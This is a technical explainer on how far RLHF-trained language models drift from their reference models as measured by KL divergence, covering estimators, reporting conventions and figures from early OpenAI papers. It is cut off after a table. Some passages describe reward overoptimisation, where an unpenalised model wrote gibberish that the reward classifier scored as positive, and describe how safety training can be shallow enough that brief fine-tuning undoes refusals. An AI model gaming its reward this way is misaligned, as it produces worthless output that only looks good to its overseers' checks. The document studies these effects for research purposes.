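# How far RLHF models drift from their reference models, measured by KL divergence

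## The KL penalty and the models it compares

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from that second model. Most versions of RLHF subtract a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the language model moves away from a frozen earlier version of itself. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers usually track this divergence during training and some publish it, which gives outsiders a measure of how far RLHF has moved a model.

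### The training pipeline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It produces a response by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. A model's drift is how much the probabilities have changed.

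*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual four training stages for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token across a broad collection of internet text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but often fails to follow instructions. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on example responses to produce the SFT model. For InstructGPT, the examples covered about 13,000 prompts and came mostly from a team of about 40 contractors.

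The third stage trains a separate reward model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from these rankings to give each response a single score. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model starts as a copy of an SFT model and answers prompts, in this case about 31,000. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of answers that scored well. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the last two stages. InstructGPT's reward model, though, learned mostly from comparisons of SFT models' answers.

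### Divergence and the penalised objective

KL divergence has a simple description. Draw many responses from the trained model; for each, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model; then average. With $p$ for the trained model, $q$ for the reference, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, the formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

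The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Natural logarithms give a result in nats.

Suppose the reference gives each of two possible responses a probability of one half, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the common phrase "KL distance" is colloquial, because the measure lacks the formal properties of a distance. RLHF penalties normally put the trained model first. In that order, the penalty is mild on a model that narrows its range and severe on one that produces text the reference would almost never write. A model that never gives one of the two responses has a divergence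 of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while a model that always gives a response the reference would produce once in a million tries has a divergence of about 13.8 nats.

Reinforcement learning with the penalty maximises

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

averaged over prompts, where $r$ is the reward model's score and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of each nat. In practice developers fold the penalty into the reward, so that a response earns $r-\beta\log(p/q)$. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, and this allows a separate charge for each token. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the resulting arrangement: the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, and the KL term applies at every one.

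Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) gave three reasons for the KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. First, it rewards variety, which works against collapse onto a single response. Second, it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. Beyond that range, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, a failure known as overoptimisation. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and readable mathematical reasoning with very wrong answers among its symptoms. The third reason was specific to their task, in which labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

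### The optimum, and what β does to it

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward and dividing by whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$p_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this equation for $r$ and putting the result into the objective gives

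$$J(p)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{opt}})$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ reaches its maximum exactly when $p$ equals $p_{\mathrm{opt}}$. The best model under the penalty is thus the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior and the optimum as that prior updated on the assumption that the model is optimal.

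A large β tilts the reference only weakly, so the optimum stays close to it. As β falls towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can produce. A one-unit reward advantage multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used.

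A small coefficient therefore permits a very large drift in theory. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's own samples. If such rewards followed a bell curve exactly, the optimal model would be $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference. That is 50 nats at the β of 0.1 they used for summarising news articles, and about 556 at the 0.03 they used for Reddit posts. These figures are only illustrative, because real scores do not follow a bell curve into its far tails, but they show that a coefficient of this size would not by itself keep a model close to its reference.

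Two further facts limit what readers can infer from a published β. First, β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which fixes the zero point but not the spread, so their 0.02 is not directly comparable with Ziegler and colleagues' 0.03. Second, training does not necessarily reach the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as an idealised calculation and PPO as one approximate way of pursuing it. Ziegler and colleagues could check the gap on a task where they knew the true reward, a classifier for positive sentiment. After two million training episodes, their model still earned clearly less than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training largely closed the gap. Runs with the same β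 and different random seeds also sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Readers therefore need the measured KL to know how far a model moved, and they cannot tell from either β or the KL alone whether it would have moved further without the penalty.

### Which model the penalty measures from

The reference in RLHF is usually the SFT, or instruction-tuned, model, according to both Lambert and *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). InstructGPT also used supervised models as references, but they differed from the SFT baselines that Ouyang and colleagues evaluated. The baselines had trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The reference models, from which reinforcement learning started, had trained for two epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

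The reference is not always the SFT model. Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained GPT-2, which they first trained further on books for the style tasks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* runs RLHF in several rounds, with the SFT model as the reference in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint in each later one. A penalty against the previous checkpoint restrains drift within each round but doesn't directly limit the total drift across rounds.

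The choice of reference decides what the penalty can limit. Write $s$ for the SFT model and $b$ for the base model. Averaged over responses from the trained model $p$, the total drift splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p}{b}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p}{s}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{s}{b}\Big]$$

The penalty includes only the part that compares $p$ with $s$. It leaves out the part that compares $s$ with $b$, which depends on how supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the responses the final model gives. That part may be large, and it can be negative if reinforcement learning favours responses that were more likely under the base model than under the SFT model. A run that ends 10 nats from its SFT model could therefore be almost any distance from its base model.

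Reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's results on some public language benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty against the base model would restore them. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they made pretrained GPT the reference and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times their default. This did not restore the benchmark results, and the reward fell sharply at the largest values of β. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage worked much better. This is one experiment on a small model, but it suggests that a penalty computed on responses to one set of prompts does not preserve the base model's abilities on other tasks.

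### Why the size of the drift matters

Developers can use measured drift as a warning of overoptimisation. It may also help explain why a short run of further fine-tuning is often enough to undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One proposed reason is that the KL penalty keeps the model close to its base, so safety training hides the base model's behaviour without removing it.

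In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that the KL term common in RLHF discourages large shifts in the weights and so leaves pretrained capabilities intact. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small model, to avoid toxic text by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no reward model; it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen reference. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its parameters hardly changed, each keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means no change of direction). When the team then multiplied seven of the internal vectors that trigger toxic output by ten, the score went back to 0.458.

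For this to explain the fragility of large chat models, the penalty must limit the drift, and the total drift from the base model must be small. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't establish either condition. Lee and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the reference term. Their reference was the pretrained model, so drift from the reference was also drift from the base. In a typical chat model the two differ because there is a supervised stage in between. They also measured closeness in the weights, but the KL term acts on output probabilities, and small weight changes had been enough to halve the toxicity score.

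Other explanations don't rely on the KL penalty. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They attribute this to training that doesn't control how many tokens deep the alignment goes. People rarely write examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also almost never samples a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar pattern from gradient descent, showing that once a response has begun as a refusal, its later tokens are already predictable and contribute little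 to learning.

The KL penalty weights each response by how often the trained model produces it, so text that the model almost never writes adds almost nothing to the penalty. If a chat model still resembles its base model deep inside a harmful answer, the more likely cause is that training seldom reached that text, since the penalty for a change there would have been small. Different training can also change where the models diverge. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and is very low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence between the versions of a model with and without safety training spreads over a stretch of assessment before the decision to answer or refuse. An average over all prompts would hide both patterns.

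The evidence on the size of the drift is old and uneven. Most published figures come from research runs of 2019 to 2024 and from open projects that release their training logs, and almost none come from the documentation of deployed products. Lambert's textbook still describes a KL penalty against a reference model as the most popular form of control in RLHF as of 2026, but practice has changed in reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify, which needs no reward model. In his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that many such recipes omit the penalty, and he names GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models among the systems trained without one. In his own group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to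 zero.

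## How to measure a model's divergence from its reference

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, and no computer can finish that sum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, expect no efficient exact method for neural networks, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. To do this they need the probability that each model gives to every token of a chosen text, which in practice usually means having both sets of weights. The estimate takes five steps:

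1. Choose the trained model, the reference model, the prompts and the sampling settings.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the trained model.
3. Compute the log-probability of every token in those responses under both models.
4. Subtract the reference's log-probabilities from the trained model's and add up the differences over each response.
5. Average over responses and prompts.

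In pseudocode:

```
for each prompt x:
    repeat m times:
        y  = sample(trained, x, temperature = 1)
        lp = log-probability of each token of y under trained, given x
        lq = log-probability of each token of y under reference, given x
        L  = sum(lp - lq)            # response tokens only
        record L and the length of y

KL per response = mean of L
KL per token    = sum of L / sum of lengths
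```

The total L is the log-ratio of the whole response.

Lambert gives a runnable version for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Anyone adapting it has to get two details right. First, a language model's output at each position is its prediction for the next token, so the code has to pair each output with the token that follows. Second, the sum should cover only the response. Lambert's shortened code adds up every token in the sequence that the sampler returns, and many samplers return the prompt with the response attached. The trained model did not generate the prompt, so a mask should remove the prompt's log-ratios, along with those of any padding added to shorter responses.

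Running the whole procedure with the reference model in both roles catches many mistakes, because every log-ratio should then be zero. If any is not, a likely cause is that the log-probabilities for one role came from the sampling software and those for the other from the training software, which can compute slightly different values. Recomputing both in the same program removes the mismatch.

### Models, prompts and sampling settings

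The choice of reference determines whether the KL divergence measures the change from reinforcement learning alone or from all post-training. Both models must use the same set of tokens. A base model used as the reference may never have seen the special token that chat models use to end each turn, and that token alone can add more than ten nats to the KL divergence for every response.

Training logs can also contain a KL figure that compares the model with a recent version of itself, not with the reference model. PPO limits how much the model changes at each update, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish between this limit and divergence from the initial model. The two can differ greatly, since many small updates can add up to a large drift.

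The choice of prompts affects the measured divergence because the published figure is an average over them. A model trained to write positive film reviews may diverge a lot from its reference on film prompts and hardly at all on arithmetic prompts. Evaluators can legitimately use prompts from the training distribution, to measure the drift that the penalty acted on, or prompts from elsewhere, to measure side effects.

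Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it samples. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. A common error is to sample at one temperature and score at another. In the previous section's example, the model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference gives each one half, and the divergence is 0.368 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.9 to about 0.988. If the scoring still uses the original probabilities, the average log-ratio becomes 0.561, which matches neither the original model's divergence from the reference nor the sharpened model's, which is 0.627.

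Top-p sampling causes a similar problem. With top-p set to 0.9, the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Scoring those samples with the full probabilities gives a biased estimate. Applying the cut to the reference as well can be worse, because the reference then gives every token it excludes a probability of zero, and one such token in a response makes the divergence infinite. The safest choice is a temperature of 1 with no cut, which is also what the penalty formula assumes. A team that wants to measure the drift users see in a product could apply the product's settings to both models, provided it reports them and checks for zero probabilities.

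### The source of the samples sets the direction

Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that the direction of a KL divergence depends on which model the samples come from. Averaging log(trained/reference) over samples from the trained model estimates KL(trained‖reference), the quantity in the RLHF penalty. Averaging log(reference/trained) over samples from the reference model estimates KL(reference‖trained).

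Lambert calls the penalty's direction "reverse KL", while many other writers call it "KL", so it is clearer to state which model comes first. Published work uses both directions. Lambert describes *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which relates a model's loss of earlier skills to a divergence with the original model first. Those figures are not directly comparable with the KL in an RLHF log.

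Averaging the log-ratio over fixed text, such as a file of human-written answers, gives neither divergence. The average measures only which model predicts that text better, and it can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. In the two-response example, a file that contains each response once gives −0.511, which is the KL divergence in the opposite direction (0.511 nats) with its sign reversed.

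Fixed text is still useful for studying text that the trained model would rarely write, as Qi and colleagues did with harmful answers. The divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities is a valid KL divergence at each position, but its average over positions describes only that text and does not estimate the drift over the trained model's own responses.

Samples can also be slightly out of date, because training systems often generate a large batch of responses and then update the model several times on that batch. Amini and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each response's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. For a one-off measurement, drawing new samples is easier.

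### Per response or per token

KL divergence can be reported as a sum over the response or as an average per token. A divergence of 20 nats per response is 0.1 nats per token if responses are 200 tokens long, and 0.4 if they are 50. A published "KL of 0.1" could therefore mean 0.1 nats per response, which is a very small divergence, or 0.1 nats per token, which is 20 nats over a 200-token response.

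The RLHF objective uses the KL divergence per response, which grows with response length. Each additional token can increase the expected divergence but never reduce it, so a cap on response length lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Two teams that measure the same model with caps of 50 and 500 tokens can report quite different totals. The token that ends the response also belongs in the sum, because a model that has learned to write longer or shorter answers has changed the probability of that token.

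Dividing KL by response length to compare tasks assumes that the divergence is spread evenly across tokens. Suppose a model differs from its reference by 10 nats in the first few tokens and not at all afterwards, a rough version of the pattern that Qi and colleagues found on harmful prompts. Its per-token KL is 0.2 nats for a 50-token answer and 0.02 for a 500-token answer, though the change in behaviour is the same.

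The average divergence per token also depends on whether tokens or responses get equal weight. If one response has 20 nats of divergence over 200 tokens and another has 20 nats over 50, dividing total divergence by total tokens gives 0.16 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' rates gives 0.25. The pseudocode divides the totals, so it does not give short responses extra weight.

Software logs do not always make clear whether KL is measured per token or per response. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used open library for reinforcement learning on language models, describes one logged metric only as the mean KL divergence between the current policy (the model in training) and the reference. It describes another, the reward that does not come from the score, as basically β times the per-token KL summed over the response. When β is not zero, dividing the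 absolute value of this metric by β gives an approximate per-response KL.

### Three estimators

The plain log-ratio in the pseudocode is the simplest estimator, and on average it gives the right answer. Single samples can be far off, though, and some are negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives that are never negative. Write $L=\log(p/q)$ for the log-ratio, with $p$ for the trained model and $q$ for the reference, and write $r=q/p$ for the probability ratio turned over, so that $L=-\log r$. The three estimators are

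$$L,\qquad \tfrac12 L^2,\qquad (r-1)-\log r$$

and each one needs an average over samples from the trained model. (Schulman's post swaps the letters $p$ and $q$.)

The half-square works because the average of $r$ over the trained model's samples is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is exactly 1 if the trained model can produce everything the reference can. Since $r=e^{-L}$, which is roughly $1-L+\tfrac12L^2$ when $L$ is small, the average of $L$ must roughly equal the average of $\tfrac12L^2$. The approximation fails once $L$ is large, because the omitted terms are no longer small.

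The third estimator, the corrected log-ratio, uses the same constraint without approximation. It adds $r-1$ to $L$, which leaves the mean unchanged because $r-1$ averages to zero. The added term also cancels much of the sampling noise when the two models are close. The result is never negative, because $\log r$ is never greater than $r-1$.

The two-response example gives these values, to three decimal places:

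| Estimator | Response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 | Response with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 | Average over the trained model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| Half its square | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| (r−1)−log r | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

The half-square is 23% too low here, but it was too high in Schulman's tests, which compared two bell curves with the same width and different centres. When the true KL was 0.005, the half-square was 0.2% too high, and its spread from sample to sample was 1.4 times the true KL, against 20 times for the plain log-ratio. When the true KL was 0.5, the half-square was 25% too high. The corrected log-ratio had no bias in either test, and its spread was no larger than the half-square's.

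The alternatives did better in these tests because the two distributions were close together, as a model is to its own version one update earlier. After RLHF, the distributions over whole responses are further apart. If the log-ratios of whole responses are normally distributed with mean $K$, the constraint on $r$ fixes their variance at $2K$. The standard deviation of the plain log-ratio, divided by the true divergence, is then $\sqrt{2/K}$. This formula matches the ratios of 20 and 2 that Schulman found in his two tests, and it gives about 0.3 when $K$ is 20. With 500 responses, the standard error on a divergence of 20 nats is about 0.3 nats, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

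As the divergence grows, the plain estimator improves but the half-square gets worse. The half-square's average under the same assumption is $K+\tfrac12K^2$, so a true divergence of 20 nats comes out as 220. Applying the half-square to each token and summing is much safer, because the log-ratio of a single token is usually small. The same formula can therefore give a reasonable estimate or one that is ten times too high, depending on whether the code squares the log-ratios before or after summing them over tokens.

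The corrected log-ratio fails differently on whole responses. When $L$ is 20, $r$ is about two billionths, so the estimator gives almost exactly 19. The missing nat should come from a tiny number of responses that the trained model almost never writes but that are far more likely under the reference, which makes $r$ enormous. Samples that miss these responses give an estimate about one nat too low, but a single one can make the estimate far too high.

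Amini and colleagues observed both problems. Their reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, which they trained with DPO to write positive ones. They compared the estimators on 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses drawn for each. With one response per prompt, the plain log-ratio gave 6.76 nats with a spread of 0.16 between repeated estimates, as the bell-curve rule predicts. The corrected log-ratio gave 6.28 with a spread of 2.54. They attribute the low average to numerical instability and the spread to negative reviews that were likely before training and very unlikely afterwards. The missing-sample effect also lowers the average and may have contributed. Several RLHF libraries use the corrected log-ratio, so it matters whether a logged value was computed over tokens, where the corrected log-ratio works well, or over whole responses.

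### Sampled tokens or the full vocabulary

The estimators above use only the probability of the token the model drew at each position, but the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A full-vocabulary estimate uses all of them to compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, then adds up these values over the response. The result is still an estimate because the text so far is sampled, but the choice of each next token no longer adds noise of its own. In the two-response example, this calculation gives 0.368 from a single sample.

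Amini and colleagues proved that this method has the same average as the plain log-ratio and never has a greater variance. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 nats with a spread of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the plain log-ratio. Variance is the square of the spread, so a team needs only about half as many responses for the same precision. The extra computation is modest because the model has to compute the full set of probabilities anyway. Storage is more of an obstacle, since the code must hold a value for every vocabulary entry at every position, at least until it has computed that position's divergence. A team can't do this calculation later from logs that keep only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities.

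The full-vocabulary line in Lambert's code shows how easily the direction of the divergence can be reversed. To compute KL(trained‖reference), PyTorch's KL function takes the reference's log-probabilities first and the trained model's second, the opposite of the order in the formula. Passing them in the formula's order computes KL(reference‖trained) instead, without raising an error.

### How one published estimator can mislead

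Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, show why a KL value has to be reported with its estimator. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to test whether several reward models together resist overoptimisation better than one, and they plotted quality against KL from the initial model. For the PPO runs they estimated KL with half the squared log-ratio, because the plain log-ratio has high variance and can be negative. Their formula averages over samples $x$ from the trained model, but they do not specify whether $x$ is a token or a whole response. The guide to their published code, *llm_optimization*, also gives no unit for the KL that the software records at each evaluation.

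Most of their PPO runs stay below 150 on this scale, but what 150 means depends on the missing detail of how the code combined the log-ratios. If it squared the log-ratio of each whole response, the true divergence is at most $\sqrt{2\times150}$, or about 17 nats, because an average is never greater than the square root of the average square. If it squared each token's log-ratio and summed over tokens, the true divergence could well be near 150 nats, and the same inequality allows up to about 277 with their limit of 256 tokens per answer. It is hard to believe that the code averaged over tokens, since a value of 150 would then require log-ratios of around 17 nats on typical tokens.

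Comparing KL values from Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with those in other papers is unsafe, but comparing the runs with each other is less of a problem because they all used the same calculation. Coste and colleagues note that the PPO scale also differs from the scale on their best-of-n plots, whose values come from a formula that looks exact but has its own problems.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

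Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. It changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of responses, and the size of the change has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues credit the formula to the 2020 paper on summarisation by Stiennon and others at OpenAI. It follows from ranking. Give every response a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a random response from the reference is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n random percentiles has the density $nu^{n-1}$. Choosing by score changes how often each percentile comes up but not which response stands at it, so the divergence between the two distributions of percentiles equals the divergence between the two distributions of responses:

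$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table lists some values of the KL divergence and of the divergence in the opposite direction, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives as $n-1-\log n$.

| n | KL(best-of-n‖reference), nats | KL(reference‖best-of-n), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
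| 64 | 3.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 12,490 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 |

The difference between the two columns is a strong reason to state the direction of the KL divergence. Best-of-64 rarely picks a response that is unlikely under its reference, so the divergence is small in the direction the RLHF penalty uses. But it almost never picks the low-scoring responses that make up much of the reference's output, which makes the divergence in the opposite direction large.

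The formula is exact when no two responses tie and no single response has a noticeable probability. Long free-form answers sampled at a temperature of 1 come close to meeting these conditions, but short answers do not, so the formula gives only an upper bound for them. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a reference model with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n picks the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability $1/2^n$. At n = 2, the true divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps increasing. The formula can therefore overstate the drift many times over for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

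Within the formula's limits, a divergence of $K$ nats matches best-of-n with n of about $e^{K+1}$ once $K$ is more than a few nats. The film-review model, at 6.76 nats, is as far from its reference as best-of-2,300. A model at 20 nats is as far away as the best of 1.3 billion samples per prompt, which nobody could draw in practice. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

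The best-of-n formula measures distance from the reference model but not quality, because it contains no term for the reward model. A reward model that ranked responses arbitrarily would produce the same divergence as a good one. Gao and colleagues make the same point about training, where a change unrelated to the reward can raise the KL with no gain and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

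### What a reported figure must state

A published KL figure is comparable with another only if the reader can find the following for both:

- the two models, including which checkpoint served as the reference
- the direction, written out as KL(first model‖second model)
- the prompts, and whether they came from the training distribution
- the source of the responses: new samples from the trained model, older samples or fixed text
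- the temperature, any top-p cut and any limit on response length
- the unit: per response or per token, and in nats or bits (20 nats is about 28.9 bits)
- the average response length, which allows an approximate conversion between per-response and per-token figures
- the estimator, and whether the code applied it to tokens or to whole responses
- the number of prompts and responses, with a standard error

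A report of the measurement might read, "KL(final model‖SFT model) = 20.0 ± 0.3 nats per response, or 0.10 per token at a mean length of 200 tokens. We sampled one new response from the final model to each of 500 held-out prompts, at temperature 1 with no top-p cut or length limit, and summed the plain log-ratio over each response." If a paper gives only a best-of-n figure, readers can judge whether the formula applies from n and the typical answer length.

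## What OpenAI's papers reported, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers published four papers in which they trained GPT models against a reward model under a KL penalty. Three contain a measured divergence or a target for one, but the fourth, on InstructGPT, appears to contain neither. InstructGPT's training data included prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground while using earlier versions trained only on demonstrations.

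In 2019, OpenAI's teams set a target KL on some tasks. In 2020 they fixed the coefficient on the KL penalty and recorded the KL at the end of training, and in 2021 they stopped training when the KL reached a budget. The 2020 values are therefore results of training, while the 2021 values and some of the 2019 values reflect limits chosen in advance.

### A controller that steers towards a target

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style. The excerpts were 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model added 24 more. The reference, which was also the starting model, was GPT-2 further trained on books, with its logits divided by 0.7. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so their KL measures distance from a sharpened GPT-2 and would be different if measured from the unsharpened model.

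Runs with the same β had ended at quite different divergences, so the team let β vary on these tasks. A controller compared the current KL, $K$, with a target, $K^{*}$, and adjusted β according to the relative error $e$:

$$e=\min\Big(0.2,\ \max\Big(-0.2,\ \frac{K}{K^{*}}-1\Big)\Big),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\Big(1+\frac{e}{10}\Big)\,\beta_{\text{old}}$$

The controller clips the error to between −0.2 and 0.2 and multiplies it by a gain of 0.1. If the target is 10 nats and the KL is 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or above, β rises by 2%, the most that one update allows, so doubling it takes about 35 updates in a row. The two models are identical when training starts, so the KL is zero and the controller cuts β by 2% per update until the KL reaches 8 nats, then by less until it reaches 10. A run had 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changes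 once per batch, it has plenty of time to settle.

Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 10 nats for the positive style and 6 for the descriptive one. A figure caption gives a target of 8 nats for a smaller model, with 124 million parameters, trained on simulated labels. They do not report the KL that the two human-feedback models reached, or the β that the controller settled on. They show measured divergences only for the small model, as points on a graph of reward against KL.

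Taken at face value, the targets are large for such short texts. Over 24 tokens, 6 nats is 0.25 per token and 10 nats is 0.42. They correspond to best-of-n sampling with n of about 1,100 and 60,000, respectively. With 5,000 human comparisons as training data, people preferred the positive model to the untrained one in 88% of contexts and the descriptive model to the untrained one in 86%.

The team also trained on the simulated sentiment reward with no penalty, and the model wrote gibberish. Its continuations for three unrelated excerpts all began with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier that supplied the reward nonetheless rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. A second run replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without using a reference model. It aimed for 30 nats of entropy, or 1.25 nats per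 token, which is roughly the variety of choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at every step. The text varied more but was still gibberish. Variety is one of the benefits that people claim for the KL penalty, but this test suggests that variety alone would not have kept the text readable, and that the penalty did so by keeping the model close to the reference model.

The penalty did not guarantee acceptable content, however. A coding error once reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The training instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even from innocent excerpts. The text still resembled natural language because the reversed code still kept the model close to its reference. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished.

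For their two summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed and did not report the KL. The reference model was GPT-2 without the extra training on books. Training with 60,000 labels changed the model's behaviour a great deal, and it then copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

Published counts of this kind can put a floor under the missing KL, because sorting outputs into two groups never increases the divergence between two models. The untrained model began its news summaries with the article's first three words 10.4% of the time, and the trained model did so 77.6% of the time. The floor is

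$$0.776\ln\frac{0.776}{0.104}+0.224\ln\frac{0.224}{0.896}\approx1.2\ \text{nats}$$

if both counts come from ordinary samples. The true figure is probably much higher, since this calculation ignores everything after the third word.

### What a smaller coefficient did to the KL

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) again used Reddit posts, but with a different reference model. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on posts and the posters' own summaries. Each supervised model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the penalty. The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and wrote summaries of up to 48 tokens, and each run lasted a million episodes.

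The appendix lists the KL for six runs in a column headed KL(ppo, sup), with the trained model first, but gives no unit. The best-of-n values in the neighbouring table match the formula with natural logarithms (3.2 for n = 64, for example), so the PPO figures are almost certainly in nats too.

Three of the runs form a proper comparison, because they share a supervised model, a reward model and a size of 1.3 billion parameters:

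| β | KL(trained‖supervised), nats per summary |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

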